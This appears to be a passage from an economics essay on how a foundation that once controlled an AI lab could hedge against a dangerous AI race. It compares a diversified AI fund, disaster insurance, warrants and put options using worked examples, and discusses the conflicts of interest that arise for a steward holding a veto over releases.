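The OpenAI Foundation is so large that selling most of its stake would reduce the whole field's dependence on AI shares, giving the remaining donors less reason to sell theirs. Coordination would help, because each large holder's best choice depends on what the others do. None has announced that it will take the others' holdings into account.

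### Hedging without the old company's shares

A steward that wants protection against a dangerous race may have no reason to rely on shares in the company it used to control. It received those shares as payment, and other assets may protect it better.

#### A fund of AI companies

A race could be dangerous whichever company is winning it. Suppose two labs are equally likely to win, and in the fast and dangerous future the winner's shares are worth 460 and the loser's 20. A fund split evenly between the two labs is worth 240 either way, like the shares in the original example. Shares in one lab are worth the same on average but may be worth only 20 when the steward needs the money.

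If every doubling of its money is equally valuable and m is 5, the steward should put 31 percent of its money into the fund, but only 12 percent into either lab alone. The fund could include chip makers and electricity companies, since they sell to every lab. Roth Tran similarly suggests that a foundation that doesn't want to own tobacco companies could buy shares in a maker of related medical devices instead, though she expects such a substitute to be a weaker hedge.

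Exchanging the old shares for a fund takes buyers, but OpenAI's staff and investors have already found some.

#### Insurance and warrants

Shares combine several bets. They pay a little when AI goes well, a lot when it advances rapidly, and almost nothing after a disaster. A steward could buy the parts it wants separately, such as a warrant that pays only if AI progress is fast and dangerous, or an insurance policy that pays only after a disaster.

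The next table uses the original four futures and assumes fair prices, meaning that each contract costs what it pays on average. The steward can spend 10 on insurance to receive 100 after a disaster, or 20 on the warrant to receive 100 in the dangerous race.

| What the steward holds | Good done if m = 1 | Good done if m = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 in cash | 155 | 235 |
| Shares worth 100 on average | 111 | 303 |
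| 90 in cash, 10 spent on insurance | 220 | 292 |
| 70 in cash, 10 spent on insurance, 20 on the warrant | 209 | 345 |

The mixture in the last row beats the shares whether m is 1 or 5, so the steward can choose it without first settling the argument about m. When m is low, most of the mixture's advantage comes from the insurance. The insurance would still be worth buying at three times the fair price.

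It is hard to find a seller for insurance that pays out after an AI disaster. The company can't sell it, because its promise to pay would be worthless after the disaster. An ordinary insurer might also fail if the disaster were large enough. Insurers cover hurricanes partly through catastrophe bonds, whose investors put up money in advance and lose it if the disaster happens. An AI version would need a trigger that everyone could recognize, such as a certain amount of damage from a single incident, and nobody has much experience pricing such a bond.

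The steward could more easily buy put options, which give the right to sell a share at a fixed price and so gain value when the share falls. But puts pay out after every crash, including those that happen because AI has disappointed. In the example, a put that pays 100 whenever the shares fall to 20 costs 40 at a fair price. Buying it adds 33 to the good the steward does if m is 1, but makes almost no difference if m is 5.

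#### A steward that keeps its veto

These alternatives create new conflicts of interest for a steward that can still block the old company's releases. If the OpenAI Foundation owned a large stake in Anthropic, it would make money whenever it delayed OpenAI. A steward holding put options on OpenAI would gain from bad news about the company, and a steward with disaster insurance would be paid if it failed to prevent a disaster. Insurers usually refuse to cover people who can cause the insured event, or charge them far more.

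A broad AI fund would have this problem least, because it would own shares in both the old company and its rivals, and gains at the rivals would roughly offset the loss from a delay at one lab. A steward that wants disaster insurance could give the money to a separate charity, with no say over releases, to buy the policy.
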